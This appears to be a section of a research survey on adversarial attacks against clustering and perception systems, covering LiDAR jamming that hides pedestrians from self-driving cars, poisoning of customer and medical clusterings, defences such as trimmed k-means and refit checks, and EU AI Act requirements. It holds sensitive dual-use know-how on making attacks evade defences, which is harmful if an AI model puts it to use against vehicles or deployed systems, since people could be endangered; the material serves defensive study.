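Almost all the early studies used the same older scanner. Sato and colleagues tested nine models in their 2023 study, and that scanner was the only one on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape in the point cloud. Many newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature so that scanners on different cars don't interfere with one another. Both features also make it hard to place false points precisely.

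Jamming requires less precision and still worked on newer scanners. It turns part of the scan into scattered noise, so a real obstacle there no longer forms a group. Signatures weakened the attack at first, but in the 2025 study it bypassed them and removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on two scanners that use them.

Earlier tests on moving vehicles used low speeds or kept the attacker close to the target. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes one in which both cars drove at similar speeds. In a 2025 study, Sato and colleagues placed the attacker at the roadside, about 110 metres from an approaching car, and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for a newer scanner without signatures and for one with them. Each scanner used a different neural detector.

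| Distance to the pedestrian | Attack success, no signatures | Detected without an attack, no signatures | Attack success, with signatures | Detected without an attack, with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. With the first scanner, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was too close to stop in time. The results for the second scanner are harder to interpret, because its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time below 40 metres even without an attack.

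Sato and colleagues argue that the scattered pattern caused by jamming shouldn't be hard to recognize, and the vehicle could then slow down. Recovering the hidden pedestrian is much harder. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), a jammed point cloud is close to random noise and no longer contains enough information to rebuild the scene.

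### A vehicle that loses its own position

Many vehicles also use their scanner to locate themselves, by aligning each new scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacked this step with a false wall that keeps changing its distance from the vehicle. In simulations with three positioning algorithms, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a false wall at a fixed distance. In a real indoor test, it succeeded nearly every time.

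*SLAMSpoof* (2025) had already demonstrated an attack on a moving robot's positioning. The earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, but D-SLAMSpoof also works in streets and buildings.

The attack could affect which points reach the clustering step, although it doesn't target clustering itself. If the vehicle's estimated position were 3 metres too far to one side, Apollo's map filter could discard the points from a pedestrian standing in the lane. None of the studies tested this combination.

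Motion sensors offer a defence because a laser can't affect them. Nagata and colleagues compare the movement these sensors measure with the movement calculated from the scans. In simulations, this caught 97% of the errors, and 96% of the alarms were correct. When the system detects an attack, it relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. The attacker must know the scanner's pattern in advance, so newer scanners that vary their timing would make the attack harder.

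### More scans and more sensors

A tracker can ignore obstacles that appear in only one scan. But suppose it accepts an obstacle after three detections in a row, and a fake obstacle appears in each scan with a probability of 75%. If the scans are independent, the fake has about a 98% chance of being accepted within 15 scans, or 1.5 seconds. Requiring more detections in a row would stop more fakes, but it would also delay braking for a child who runs into the road.

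Tracking helps even less against jamming. A tracker can keep an obstacle on record briefly after the sensor stops detecting it, but a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to get from 70 to 20 metres from the obstacle. If the jamming starts before the first detection, the tracker has no record of the obstacle to keep.

A camera or radar provides a check on the laser scanner, but how much it helps depends on how the vehicle combines the sensors. If the vehicle brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide a pedestrian but only one to invent a wall. If it brakes only when all the sensors agree, inventing a wall becomes harder and hiding a pedestrian becomes easier. Adding more laser scanners gives limited protection because, according to Sato and colleagues, they usually cover separate areas to avoid interference, and an attacker could jam several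 at once.

Sato and colleagues expect other types of sensor to help but don't consider them a sufficient defence, because researchers have also found ways to attack cameras and radar. Their self-driving vehicle detected obstacles with its laser scanner, so the crash doesn't show what a car that also used cameras would have done.

Radar returns far fewer points per object than a laser scanner, and some systems group those points with DBSCAN. A few false points could be enough to create a radar cluster or merge separate ones. This is an inference from how DBSCAN works, since all the attacks described above were on laser scanners or the software that processes their data.

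### How far this is from a real road

No single test has combined all the conditions of a real attack. Cao and Sun and their colleagues mostly inserted false points into recorded scans. The car in the 60 km/h tests wasn't driving itself. The vehicle that did drive itself into an obstacle was moving at walking pace and used an older scanner. Both experiments took place on private roads, and the attackers knew the scanner's height. Commercial robotaxis may also have unpublished defences.

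None of the studies describes a malicious attack on a vehicle in traffic, but Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to one on a public road. They warned several companies before publishing. Someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler options, such as throwing a rock. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead use a laser to make self-driving cars look unreliable. The beam is invisible, so a car that stopped for a false wall would seem to have braked for no reason, and investigators might need the raw scans to tell an attack from a malfunction.

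## Which general defences protect clustering?

No single defence stops all the attacks described so far. An operator can apply defences to the data before clustering, to the clustering algorithm, to the training of a neural network, or to the decision to start using new groups. Each defence makes some attacks harder, but an attacker who knows about it can usually adapt.

### Limits on who supplies the data

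Operators can record the provenance of their data, meaning which account, hospital or sensor supplied each record and when. This doesn't stop an attack, but it lets the operator delete everything from a dishonest source and cluster the rest again. The operator can also check a source's influence by leaving it out, rerunning the clustering and seeing which of the remaining records change groups. Doing this for each of the 12 hospitals behind the SENECA sepsis phenotypes would take 12 extra runs.

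A limit on records per source reduces the number of records an attacker can add. The competitor in the earlier example needed 2,000 accounts. If the shop merges all accounts that use the same payment card, the competitor also needs 2,000 cards. However, a family sharing a card then counts as one customer.

An attacker who knows about a limit on records per source will spread the false records over more sources, so the limit works only if sources are hard to fake, which email addresses are not. The limit also doesn't help when there is only one source, such as a pump's only temperature sensor. There seem to be no published tests of source limits against attacks on clustering.

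### Removing outliers first

Many analysts delete unusual records before clustering. In the single-linkage example, one false customer who spent $5 joined a group that ended at $3 to a group that began at $7. A filter that deletes anyone with fewer than four other customers within $1 would remove that false customer. But the attacker can get past this filter by placing five false customers at $5 instead of one, because each then has four others within $1.

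The filter also deletes the records of honest customers with rare habits. In the study by Chhabra and colleagues, a distance-based filter did not catch most of the altered images.

### Trimmed k-means

Trimming removes outliers during the clustering instead of beforehand. *Trimmed k-means* dates from 1997, and *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) counts it among the earliest attempts to make k-means robust. The analyst chooses the number of clusters and a share α of records to leave out, and the program then works like this:

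1. Assign every record to its nearest centroid.
2. Drop the share α of records that lie farthest from their centroids.
3. Recompute each centroid as the average of its remaining records.
4. Repeat, with the dropped records back in the pool, until nothing changes.

If a false customer who spends $22 is added to the six who spend $1, $2, $3, $9, $10 and $11, ordinary k-means with two clusters gives the false customer its own cluster and merges the two real groups. Suppose trimmed k-means may drop one record in seven and starts with centroids at $3 and $11. It drops the false customer, who is $11 from the nearest centroid, because nobody else is more than $2 away. The centroids then move to $2 and $10, the next pass drops the same record, and the real groups stay separate.

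A bad start can still ruin the result. With starting centroids at $2 and $22, the false record sits exactly on a centroid, so the program drops the honest $11 customer and gets stuck. That result has a squared error of 70, compared with 4 for the good one. An analyst who tries many starts and keeps the lowest error will therefore choose the good result, although the same practice helped the attacker when the analyst used ordinary k-means.

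The attacker's simplest response is to add one more false record than the program can drop. If there are two false customers at $22 and the program can drop only one record, keeping the real groups separate gives an error of 112, while merging them gives 70. A larger α would stop this attack, but the program always drops its full share, even in a month with no attack. The obvious way to handle the honest customers it drops is to assign them to the nearest centroid.

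Trimming also misses altered records with ordinary values. Suppose the seventh customer is honest and spends $5.90. The program drops this customer as the farthest from any centroid, finds centroids at $2 and $10, and assigns the customer to the low spenders. Now the $3 customer raises their spending to $10. The altered record lies on a centroid, so it is the last one the program would drop. The program again drops the $5.90 customer, but the low centroid is now $1.50, so the program assigns that customer to the high spenders.

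Ordinary k-means would have kept the $5.90 customer in the low cluster, because their own spending raises the low centroid to about $2.97. In this example, trimming makes spill-over easier because customers near a border no longer influence its position.

### What the guarantees cover

*Modelling Data Dispersion Degree in Automatic Robust Estimation* (2014) summarizes how trimmed and ordinary k-means compare on formal measures of robustness. In trimmed k-means, a record far outside the clusters has practically no influence on the centroids, and the breakdown point for well-clustered data is much larger than in ordinary k-means.

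*Robust Bregman Clustering* (Brécheteau, Fischer and Levrard, 2018) extends trimming to a wide family of distance measures. For every measure in that family, one hostile record can move the untrimmed centroids arbitrarily far, while the trimmed version tolerates a positive share of hostile records. That share is limited because a small cluster can be confused with noise, so small segments get the least protection. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for choosing the trimming share and the number of clusters from the data.

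These guarantees limit how far an attacker can push the centroids, but a customer can still change groups, as the $5.90 customer shows.

Another approach uses the median instead of the average to set each cluster's centre. If the run starts from last month's centroids, a false customer joins the high spenders and moves their centre from $10 to $10.50, whether the false amount is $22 or $2,200. Ordinary k-means with the same start fails once the amount passes $34. *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* proves that a method based on medians of each feature makes as few grouping errors as possible for certain well-behaved data, even with hostile outliers, if it starts from a reasonably good clustering.

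*A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (2024) provides a way to initialize clustering. For a fixed number of clusters of reasonable size, the method tolerates outliers that make up a constant share of the data.

### Certificates for single records

Researchers can sometimes give a classifier a certificate, which is a proof that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter the output. A frozen clustering model is in effect a classifier that outputs cluster numbers, so certificates can apply to it too.

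With frozen k-means centroids, the certificate is exact and takes almost no computation. It uses the formula for moving a patient to another phenotype, (d₂² − d₁²) / 2g, where g is now the distance between the two centroids. Gita, the borderline customer in the first shop, is 3.75 from her own centroid and 5.66 from the other, and the centroids are 9.38 apart. The result is 0.96, so changing her record by less than about one order or $10 of average spending can't move her to the other group.

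Neural networks need a more expensive method called *randomized smoothing*. The program adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, gives the certified size of change as

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of how often the two most common answers occur. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and answers that occur 90% and 10% of the time, the result is about 0.64. The main drawback is speed. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), predictions and certificates take so long that real-world use is difficult.

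Such certificates limit obfuscation but not poisoning. If an attacker has already shifted the centroids, the certificate only proves that Gita's assignment to the wrong group is stable. Apart from the conditions for convex clustering described below, there seem to be no recent certificates for refitted clustering.

### Voting among clusterings

*Ensemble clustering* combines many runs by counting shared groups, as SENECA's consensus k-means did, so one bad run should matter little.

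In *Generative Adversarial Attack on Ensemble Clustering*, Kumar, Kumar and Shao attacked an ensemble of 1,500 k-means runs. They altered the table of results from those runs but not the original records, as a dishonest participant in a distributed system might. They calculated damaging changes to the whole table and selected the 500 runs that these changes affected most. They then trained a neural network to produce a milder version of the altered table, which would be harder to notice. The network also worked on new data from the same source.

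Agreement with the correct groups, measured by normalized mutual information (NMI), fell on all 11 image collections. NMI dropped from 0.53 to 0.18 on handwritten digits and from 0.60 to 0.07 on Amazon product photographs. The smallest relative loss was on a collection of faces, from 0.43 to 0.31. Although the attack targeted a third of the runs, the network rewrote the whole table, so the votes from the other runs may have changed slightly too.

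An attacker can change the result of a vote among clustering runs even when two-thirds of the runs are honest. Suppose two similar records share a group in 60% of the 1,000 honest runs, and two dissimilar records do so in 20%. The honest counts are 600 and 200. If the attacker's 500 runs always separate the similar pair and always join the dissimilar one, the totals become 600 and 700. In general, an attacker who controls a share f of the runs can reverse the order of the two pairs' counts whenever their honest rates differ by less than f/(1 − f). This limit is 50 percentage points if the attacker controls a third of the runs, but only about 5 points if the attacker controls 5%.

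Voting protects even less against poisoned records that are included in every run, as they would have been in SENECA. The operator could instead split the customers into 20 separate subsets, cluster each one, and use each resulting set of centroids to group all the customers, counting each grouping as one vote. Ten false accounts could then corrupt at most ten votes. If two customers share a group in 16 of the 20 votes, an attacker would have to corrupt at least six of those votes to remove the majority.

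This design is derived from the arithmetic and still needs testing. It would fail against 2,000 accounts spread over all the subsets. It would also weaken small segments, since a segment of 30 customers would have only one or two members in each subset.

### Training on altered images

Deep clustering depends on a network that places similar images close together. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, points out that clustering is harder to defend than matching an image to a stored template, because the attacker may have altered both images being compared but can't change a stored template.

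Ke's defence trains several networks together:

1. It divides the training images into as many equal parts as there are networks, and each network trains on all parts except one. With three networks, each sees a different two thirds of the data.
2. It alters the images so that they mislead the whole set of networks, not just the one in training.
3. Each network trains on both ordinary and altered images.
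4. At the end, the networks vote.

In the tests, the attacker had complete knowledge of the networks, could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, and refined each alteration over ten steps. The table compares no defence, ordinary training on altered images, and Ke's method. "Correct neighbour" is the share of images whose nearest neighbour shows the same kind of bird, model of car or item of clothing.

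| Images | Defence | Correct neighbour, no attack | Correct neighbour, attack | NMI, no attack | NMI, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | None | 53% | 7% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Birds | Ordinary | 53% | 18% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Birds | Ke | 53% | 24% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Cars | None | 51% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Cars | Ordinary | 40% | 14% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Cars | Ke | 55% | 23% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Clothing | None | 61% | 16% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
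| Clothing | Ordinary | 57% | 38% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Clothing | Ke | 59% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Ke's method did better than ordinary training and lost little accuracy on unaltered images, but attacks still removed more than half of the correct neighbours for birds and cars. The NMI for clothing is inflated because the test had only about 14,000 photographs of nearly 4,000 items.

The operator has to train several networks and keep generating new alterations during training. The final vote gives an attacker no gradient, or direction of improvement, to follow, but the attacker can use the gradients of the individual networks, as Ke's training procedure does. A different kind of attack may also succeed, as one did against RUC, the earlier defence for deep clustering.

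None of these defences removes a backdoor introduced through the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by training a new student network to copy its groupings on a small set of clean images. The student recovered much of the lost clustering ability but kept part of the backdoor.

### How far convex clustering can move

*Convex clustering* gives every record xᵢ its own movable centre yᵢ and minimizes

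½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖.

The first sum keeps each centre near its record, and the second pulls the centres together. Records whose centres coincide form a cluster. The weight wᵢⱼ sets the strength of the pull between centres i and j, and a larger γ strengthens every pull. The problem has exactly one solution, so random starting points can't change the groups.

If the weights are fixed, a standard property of such problems means that the centres can't move farther than the records did, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. But a small change to the records may still separate two centres that coincided, which splits a cluster.

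Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, give conditions under which altered data still produces the original groups. With two clusters and all weights equal to 1, γ must meet two requirements:

- For each cluster, it must be at least the largest distance between two members divided by the number of members.
- It must be less than the distance between the two cluster averages divided by the total number of records.

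For the values 0, 2, 10 and 14, any γ from 2 up to 2.75 therefore guarantees the groups {0, 2} and {10, 14}.

Zheng and Li calculate that the conditions can still hold if an attacker changes the 10 to anything between 8.8 and 22.7. But the permitted range of γ depends on the altered data, so an analyst who had fixed γ at 2.4 beforehand would have a guarantee only if the new value was between 9.2 and 18.8. If the attacker chose 20, the algorithm would put 14 and 20 in separate clusters and return three groups.

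They also tested the method on the petal widths of 100 iris flowers, adding the same amount to five of them. The groups stayed the same until the amount reached 4.3, when six flowers changed groups, including at least one that had not been altered. Petal width never exceeds 2.5 centimetres in this dataset, so a basic range check would have caught the alteration well before that point.

The theorem covers changes to existing records but not the addition of new ones. It is most useful to an operator who has a trusted copy of the data and wants to know which alterations would be harmless.

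### Walls around normal regions

The defences so far try to put every record in the right group. Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu (2018), in *Adversarial Clustering*, leave doubtful records without a label. Their method is for security data in which experts have labelled a few records as normal or as attacks:

1. It divides the range of each feature into sections, which together form a grid of cells. Distances between records in neighbouring cells determine what counts as close and what counts as dense.
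2. A simple classifier uses the labelled records to score all the others, and the scores adjust the density around each record.
3. Dense areas with clear scores become normal or attack regions. The method then clusters all the data again without labels to find clusters that contain both kinds, and marks the area between them as mixed.
4. It draws a "defensive wall" around the centre of each normal region. Records inside count as relatively safe, and people should examine everything outside.

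This helps against bridging, because false records in a gap can create a mixed area without making the whole merged cluster look normal.

To choose the size of the wall, Wei and colleagues simulated a game in which an attacker moves records towards the normal centre but loses value by changing them. When the defender went first, they chose a wall sized to hold 29% of normal records, and the attacker then moved the attack records 78% of the way to the centre. When the attacker went first, they moved the records only 20% of the way, and the defender could use a wall that held 95%. Wei and colleagues recommend walls sized for 60% to 80%, which leave 20% to 40% of the records in a normal region outside the wall even if the data fits the assumed bell shape.

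In a simulation with a new, unlabelled cluster, the method left the cluster for inspection, while two competing methods classified it as normal. A harder test used about 25,000 network connections from a 1999 collection, with 100 labelled records in each of 100 runs. The median share of normal records inside the walls was between 85% and 87%, so about one in seven "relatively safe" records was an attack. These attacks were not adapted to evade the walls. An informed attacker could imitate normal traffic more closely or try to corrupt some of the 100 labels.

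### Control of refits

Poisoning takes effect only when the operator starts using the new groups, so an operator who refits on a schedule can check them first:

1. Store the data, settings and centroids of the last trusted model.
2. Fit the new model, but keep using the old one.
3. Sort the customers whose records haven't changed with both models, and count how many would switch groups.
4. If too many would switch, hold back the new model and look for the cause.
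5. If a problem appears after the change, return to the stored model and delete the suspect records before refitting.

In the first shop, the false account with 20 orders would move Gita, one of seven unaltered customers, to a different cluster. Refitting the model without accounts opened since the last trusted version would return her to her original cluster, which suggests that the new account caused the move. The shop could also cluster only orders past their return deadline. The attacker planned to return the goods, so the shop would never count those orders, but its data would be several weeks old.

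The number of customers who switch clusters is a better warning sign of an attack than normalized mutual information (NMI) alone. As Zheng and Li made larger changes to the iris data, NMI fell to 0 and then rose again, so a severe attack could have a higher NMI than a milder one.

If the shop accepts any refit that moves fewer than 1% of customers to a different segment, an attacker who knows this will make changes slowly. Twelve monthly refits could then move up to 12% of customers without an alarm. Also comparing each new model with the one from a year earlier would reveal the total change, but legitimate changes in customer behaviour could add up to a similar total, so someone would have to work out the cause. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies robustness certificates for models that keep learning while an attacker adapts to them, but it doesn't cover clustering.

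Returning to an old model is safe only if that model was clean. Kloft and Laskov's proposal to return an anomaly detector to an earlier state after too many false alarms has the same limitation. A vehicle that clusters every laser scan from scratch can't hold back a refit, so it has to rely on checks against earlier scans and other sensors.

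## What do laws and safety standards require?

The European Union's AI Act will require some clustering systems to withstand data poisoning, but not before December 2027. The Act sets no limit on how many customers, patients or objects an attack may move into another group.

Complying with the AI Act doesn't show that a system meets other requirements, such as those in US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices, UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity or the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems.

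### What is in force in December 2026

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every EU country. It also covers companies elsewhere if someone uses their AI system's output in the EU. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The strictest duties, for *high-risk* systems, were due to apply from August 2026.

A second regulation postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates:

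- 2 December 2027 for AI with a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a lack of technical standards contributed to the delay.

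The high-risk rules apply to systems introduced before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a bank introduces a clustering system in November 2027 and refits it every month, each refit could move thousands of customers between segments without changing the design. It isn't clear whether a refit counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, the bank could keep refitting the system for years without coming under the rules.

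Even an ordinary shop that uses AI must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Companies can choose whether to follow a *harmonised standard*, but the law presumes that companies that follow one meet the requirements that standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European AI standards is continuing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law, but these are not binding.

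### Does clustering count as AI?

The EU AI Act defines an AI system broadly as one that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendments did not change this definition. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) name clustering and anomaly detection as techniques for learning from unlabelled data, and give the example of software that groups chemical compounds to find possible new drugs.

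The guidelines don't count some simple software as AI, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, a dashboard that only displays sales figures, or a forecast that just repeats the historical average. By the same reasoning, the Act might not cover a chart of customer clusters that nobody acts on, but it would probably cover clusters that trigger coupons.

The guidelines leave it unclear whether the simplest anomaly detector, which compares each reading with an average, counts as AI. They exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, but they also list anomaly detection as an AI technique.

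### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and applies only to high-risk systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains these main duties:

1. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
2. The instructions for use must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.
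3. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup systems are one way to achieve this.
4. If the system keeps learning after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
5. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

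The fifth duty includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack. Article 15 lists data poisoning (described there as manipulation of the training data), *model poisoning* (tampering with ready-made components used in training), *adversarial examples* (inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes) and attacks on confidentiality.

These duties are hard to apply to clustering. Accuracy, for example, is hard to measure because there are usually no correct groups to compare the results against. A lender could instead declare how well its segments predict which borrowers will default. Suppose it divides 1,000 borrowers into a cheap segment and an expensive one, and refitting on poisoned data moves 30 borrowers from each segment into the other. If the same number of people in both groups of 30 later default, each segment's default rate and the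 declared accuracy stay the same, even though 60 people now pay a different price.

The duty on systems that keep learning seems to apply to the industrial detectors that retrain on the readings they accept. But it concerns "possibly biased outputs", and a cluster centre that an attacker has shifted may not count as bias.

The definition of poisoning also suits some algorithms better than others. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. The centroids of k-means are such parameters, so adding false accounts before a refit would be data poisoning. Single linkage has no centroids to fit, and a false record that bridges two groups looks more like an adversarial example. Yet the algorithm makes no mistake when it joins the groups, because it is meant to join close records. The general duty to resist attempts to alter outputs probably covers bridging anyway.

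A similar question affects the Act's rules on data quality. For high-risk systems built without training a model, those rules cover only the data used for testing. A provider could argue that single linkage involves no training, so the rules do not cover the records it clusters in everyday use.

Article 15 is also written for attackers who are outsiders. Someone who breaks into a hospital's database or aims a laser at a car is clearly an outsider. But a household that does its washing later to get into a cluster with cheaper electricity isn't doing anything unauthorised, and a hospital that contributes misleading records may have permission to contribute. The duty to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, might cover such cases.

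Some of these difficulties are specific to clustering, but the article is also vague for other kinds of AI. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its legal terms with machine learning research. They hope to help develop the standards and measurement methods the law still needs.

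### When a customer segment becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. Its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, or it can be part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

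For customer segments, the most relevant entry in Annex III is the one on essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists its four uses:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services
- judging an individual's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls

Annex III doesn't list ordinary coupons, product advertising or electricity pricing, although electricity pricing gave customers the clearest reason to switch clusters. It covers electricity supply only for AI that helps keep the infrastructure safe.

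Grouping customers into segments doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, but using a segment to decide on a loan can. A lender can't avoid the rules by separating the clustering from the final decision, because under the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's category either.

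The Act exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover *profiling*, which means automatically evaluating people's characteristics or behaviour from their personal data. The draft counts placing people in a group to predict, for example, their interests or likely behaviour as profiling. Sorting people by age or height alone isn't necessarily profiling. A lender that clusters people by spending and missed payments to predict defaults would be profiling them, so it couldn't use the exemption.

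A lender that assesses only companies isn't covered, because the credit entry concerns individuals. The authorities can fine a provider that wrongly treats a system as exempt in order to avoid the rules.

The AI Act leaves the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, in place, so a shop whose segments aren't high-risk still has to follow the GDPR when it clusters personal data.

### From sepsis research to a medical product

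The AI Act doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't cover a project like the SENECA sepsis study. Development and testing before a product's release are also exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not.

Software that assigns patients to the SENECA phenotypes could be high-risk if a company sold it to hospitals. To qualify, it would have to count as a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device laws would have to require an outside body to assess it. Article 15 would then apply from 2 August 2028.

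The duties may change before then. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give at least as much protection as the AI Act. The Commission can limit the Act's corresponding duties there, including those in Article 15, but only if overall protection doesn't fall.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that changes the system's purpose. A yearly refit might not count if the provider described it in the original assessment. But the provider can plan the procedure without knowing which groups it will produce, so a poisoned refit could at first look like a routine update.

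### Factories and utilities

Whether an anomaly detector is high-risk depends mainly on whether it protects people or equipment from harm. A *safety component* is a part intended to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. In the European Commission's draft, examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal system behaviour and detecting worn parts that could hurt someone if they failed.

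A system used only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, so a camera that looks for scratches on furniture would fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules might cover a camera that checks brake parts for cracks, because missing a crack could endanger someone.

For machinery, Article 15 won't apply directly even to a high-risk detector. Most of the Act's high-risk duties apply only to products in Section A of Annex I, and the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

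Annex III provides a separate route for AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic management or in critical digital infrastructure. The operator must also be one that its country has officially identified as critical. The European Commission's draft includes these examples:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on power distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions of the grid |
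| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Safety component |
| Monitors a power grid's computer network for intruders | No | Used only for cybersecurity |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Separate systems handle safety |

An intruder has an obvious reason to poison the third system, but Article 15 won't require that system to resist poisoning. The draft excludes the system because it operates independently of the equipment that runs the grid. This reasonably limits the law to physical danger, but it leaves out a tool that could warn of an attack on that equipment.

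The rules for a detector can also depend on where it is used. A detector that protects drinking water could come under Article 15 from December 2027 if it is used in a water company that its country has identified as critical. The same detector in a chocolate factory would come under Article 15 only if it were a safety component of a product in Section A.

### Vehicles

The European Commission's draft gives lane assistance as an example of a vehicle function that can be a safety component. The manufacturer may offer it for convenience, but it could cause a crash by steering unexpectedly. This reasoning applies even more clearly to software that groups laser points into pedestrians and cars.

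The AI Act lists the EU's motor-vehicle laws in Section B of Annex I, so it can classify a vehicle's perception system as high-risk without applying Article 15 to it. The EU is supposed to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to the vehicle laws "in due course". The Digital Omnibus sets a deadline for the equivalent change to the machinery rules but none for vehicles.

EU countries can already allow real-world tests that check AI in Section B products against Articles 8 to 15, but they must first set detailed rules for the tests and notify the Commission. Manufacturers could use these tests to study attacks like laser jamming under more realistic conditions, but the Digital Omnibus doesn't require them to run the tests.

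Article 15 can apply directly to roadside equipment. The draft's examples of high-risk infrastructure include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, provided that the road authority or traffic-system operator using it is officially designated as critical.

### How much change is too much?

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy, resistance to attack or changes in cluster membership. A single threshold for all AI would make little sense, since sending a customer the wrong coupon is much less serious than failing to detect a pedestrian. But the article doesn't set thresholds for individual uses either. For credit scoring, for example, it doesn't specify whether moving 1% of unaltered customers to another segment would be acceptable.

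Standards could fill this gap, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together. A standard could limit changes in cluster membership, or it could only require companies to choose and justify their own limit.

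Some providers may be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity covers the relevant requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider must still meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

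| Use | Instrument | Legal force | Main duty | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons and ordinary advertising | AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Support staff's understanding of AI | Any duty to resist attacks |
| Credit, life and health insurance | AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Resist poisoning and other attacks; declare accuracy | How many people may change segment |
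| Disease research | AI Act | Exempt if solely for research | None under the Act | How stable a subtype must be |
| High-risk medical software | AI Act, Article 15, alongside device law | Article 15 binding from 2 August 2028 | Same as for credit | How many patients may change subtype |
| Safety monitoring by critical utilities | AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Same as for credit | How far the learned normal range may move |
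| High-risk AI in machinery | Machinery Regulation | AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | Equivalent protection to the AI Act | Details left to the Commission |
| Vehicle perception | AI Act, Section B, and vehicle laws | Classification under the AI Act; duties under vehicle laws | Requirements like Articles 8 to 15, once adopted | When they will apply and how many objects may be lost or merged |
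| High-risk uses under Article 15 | Harmonised AI standards | Voluntary | Following them gives a presumption of compliance | Whether they will limit changes in cluster membership |
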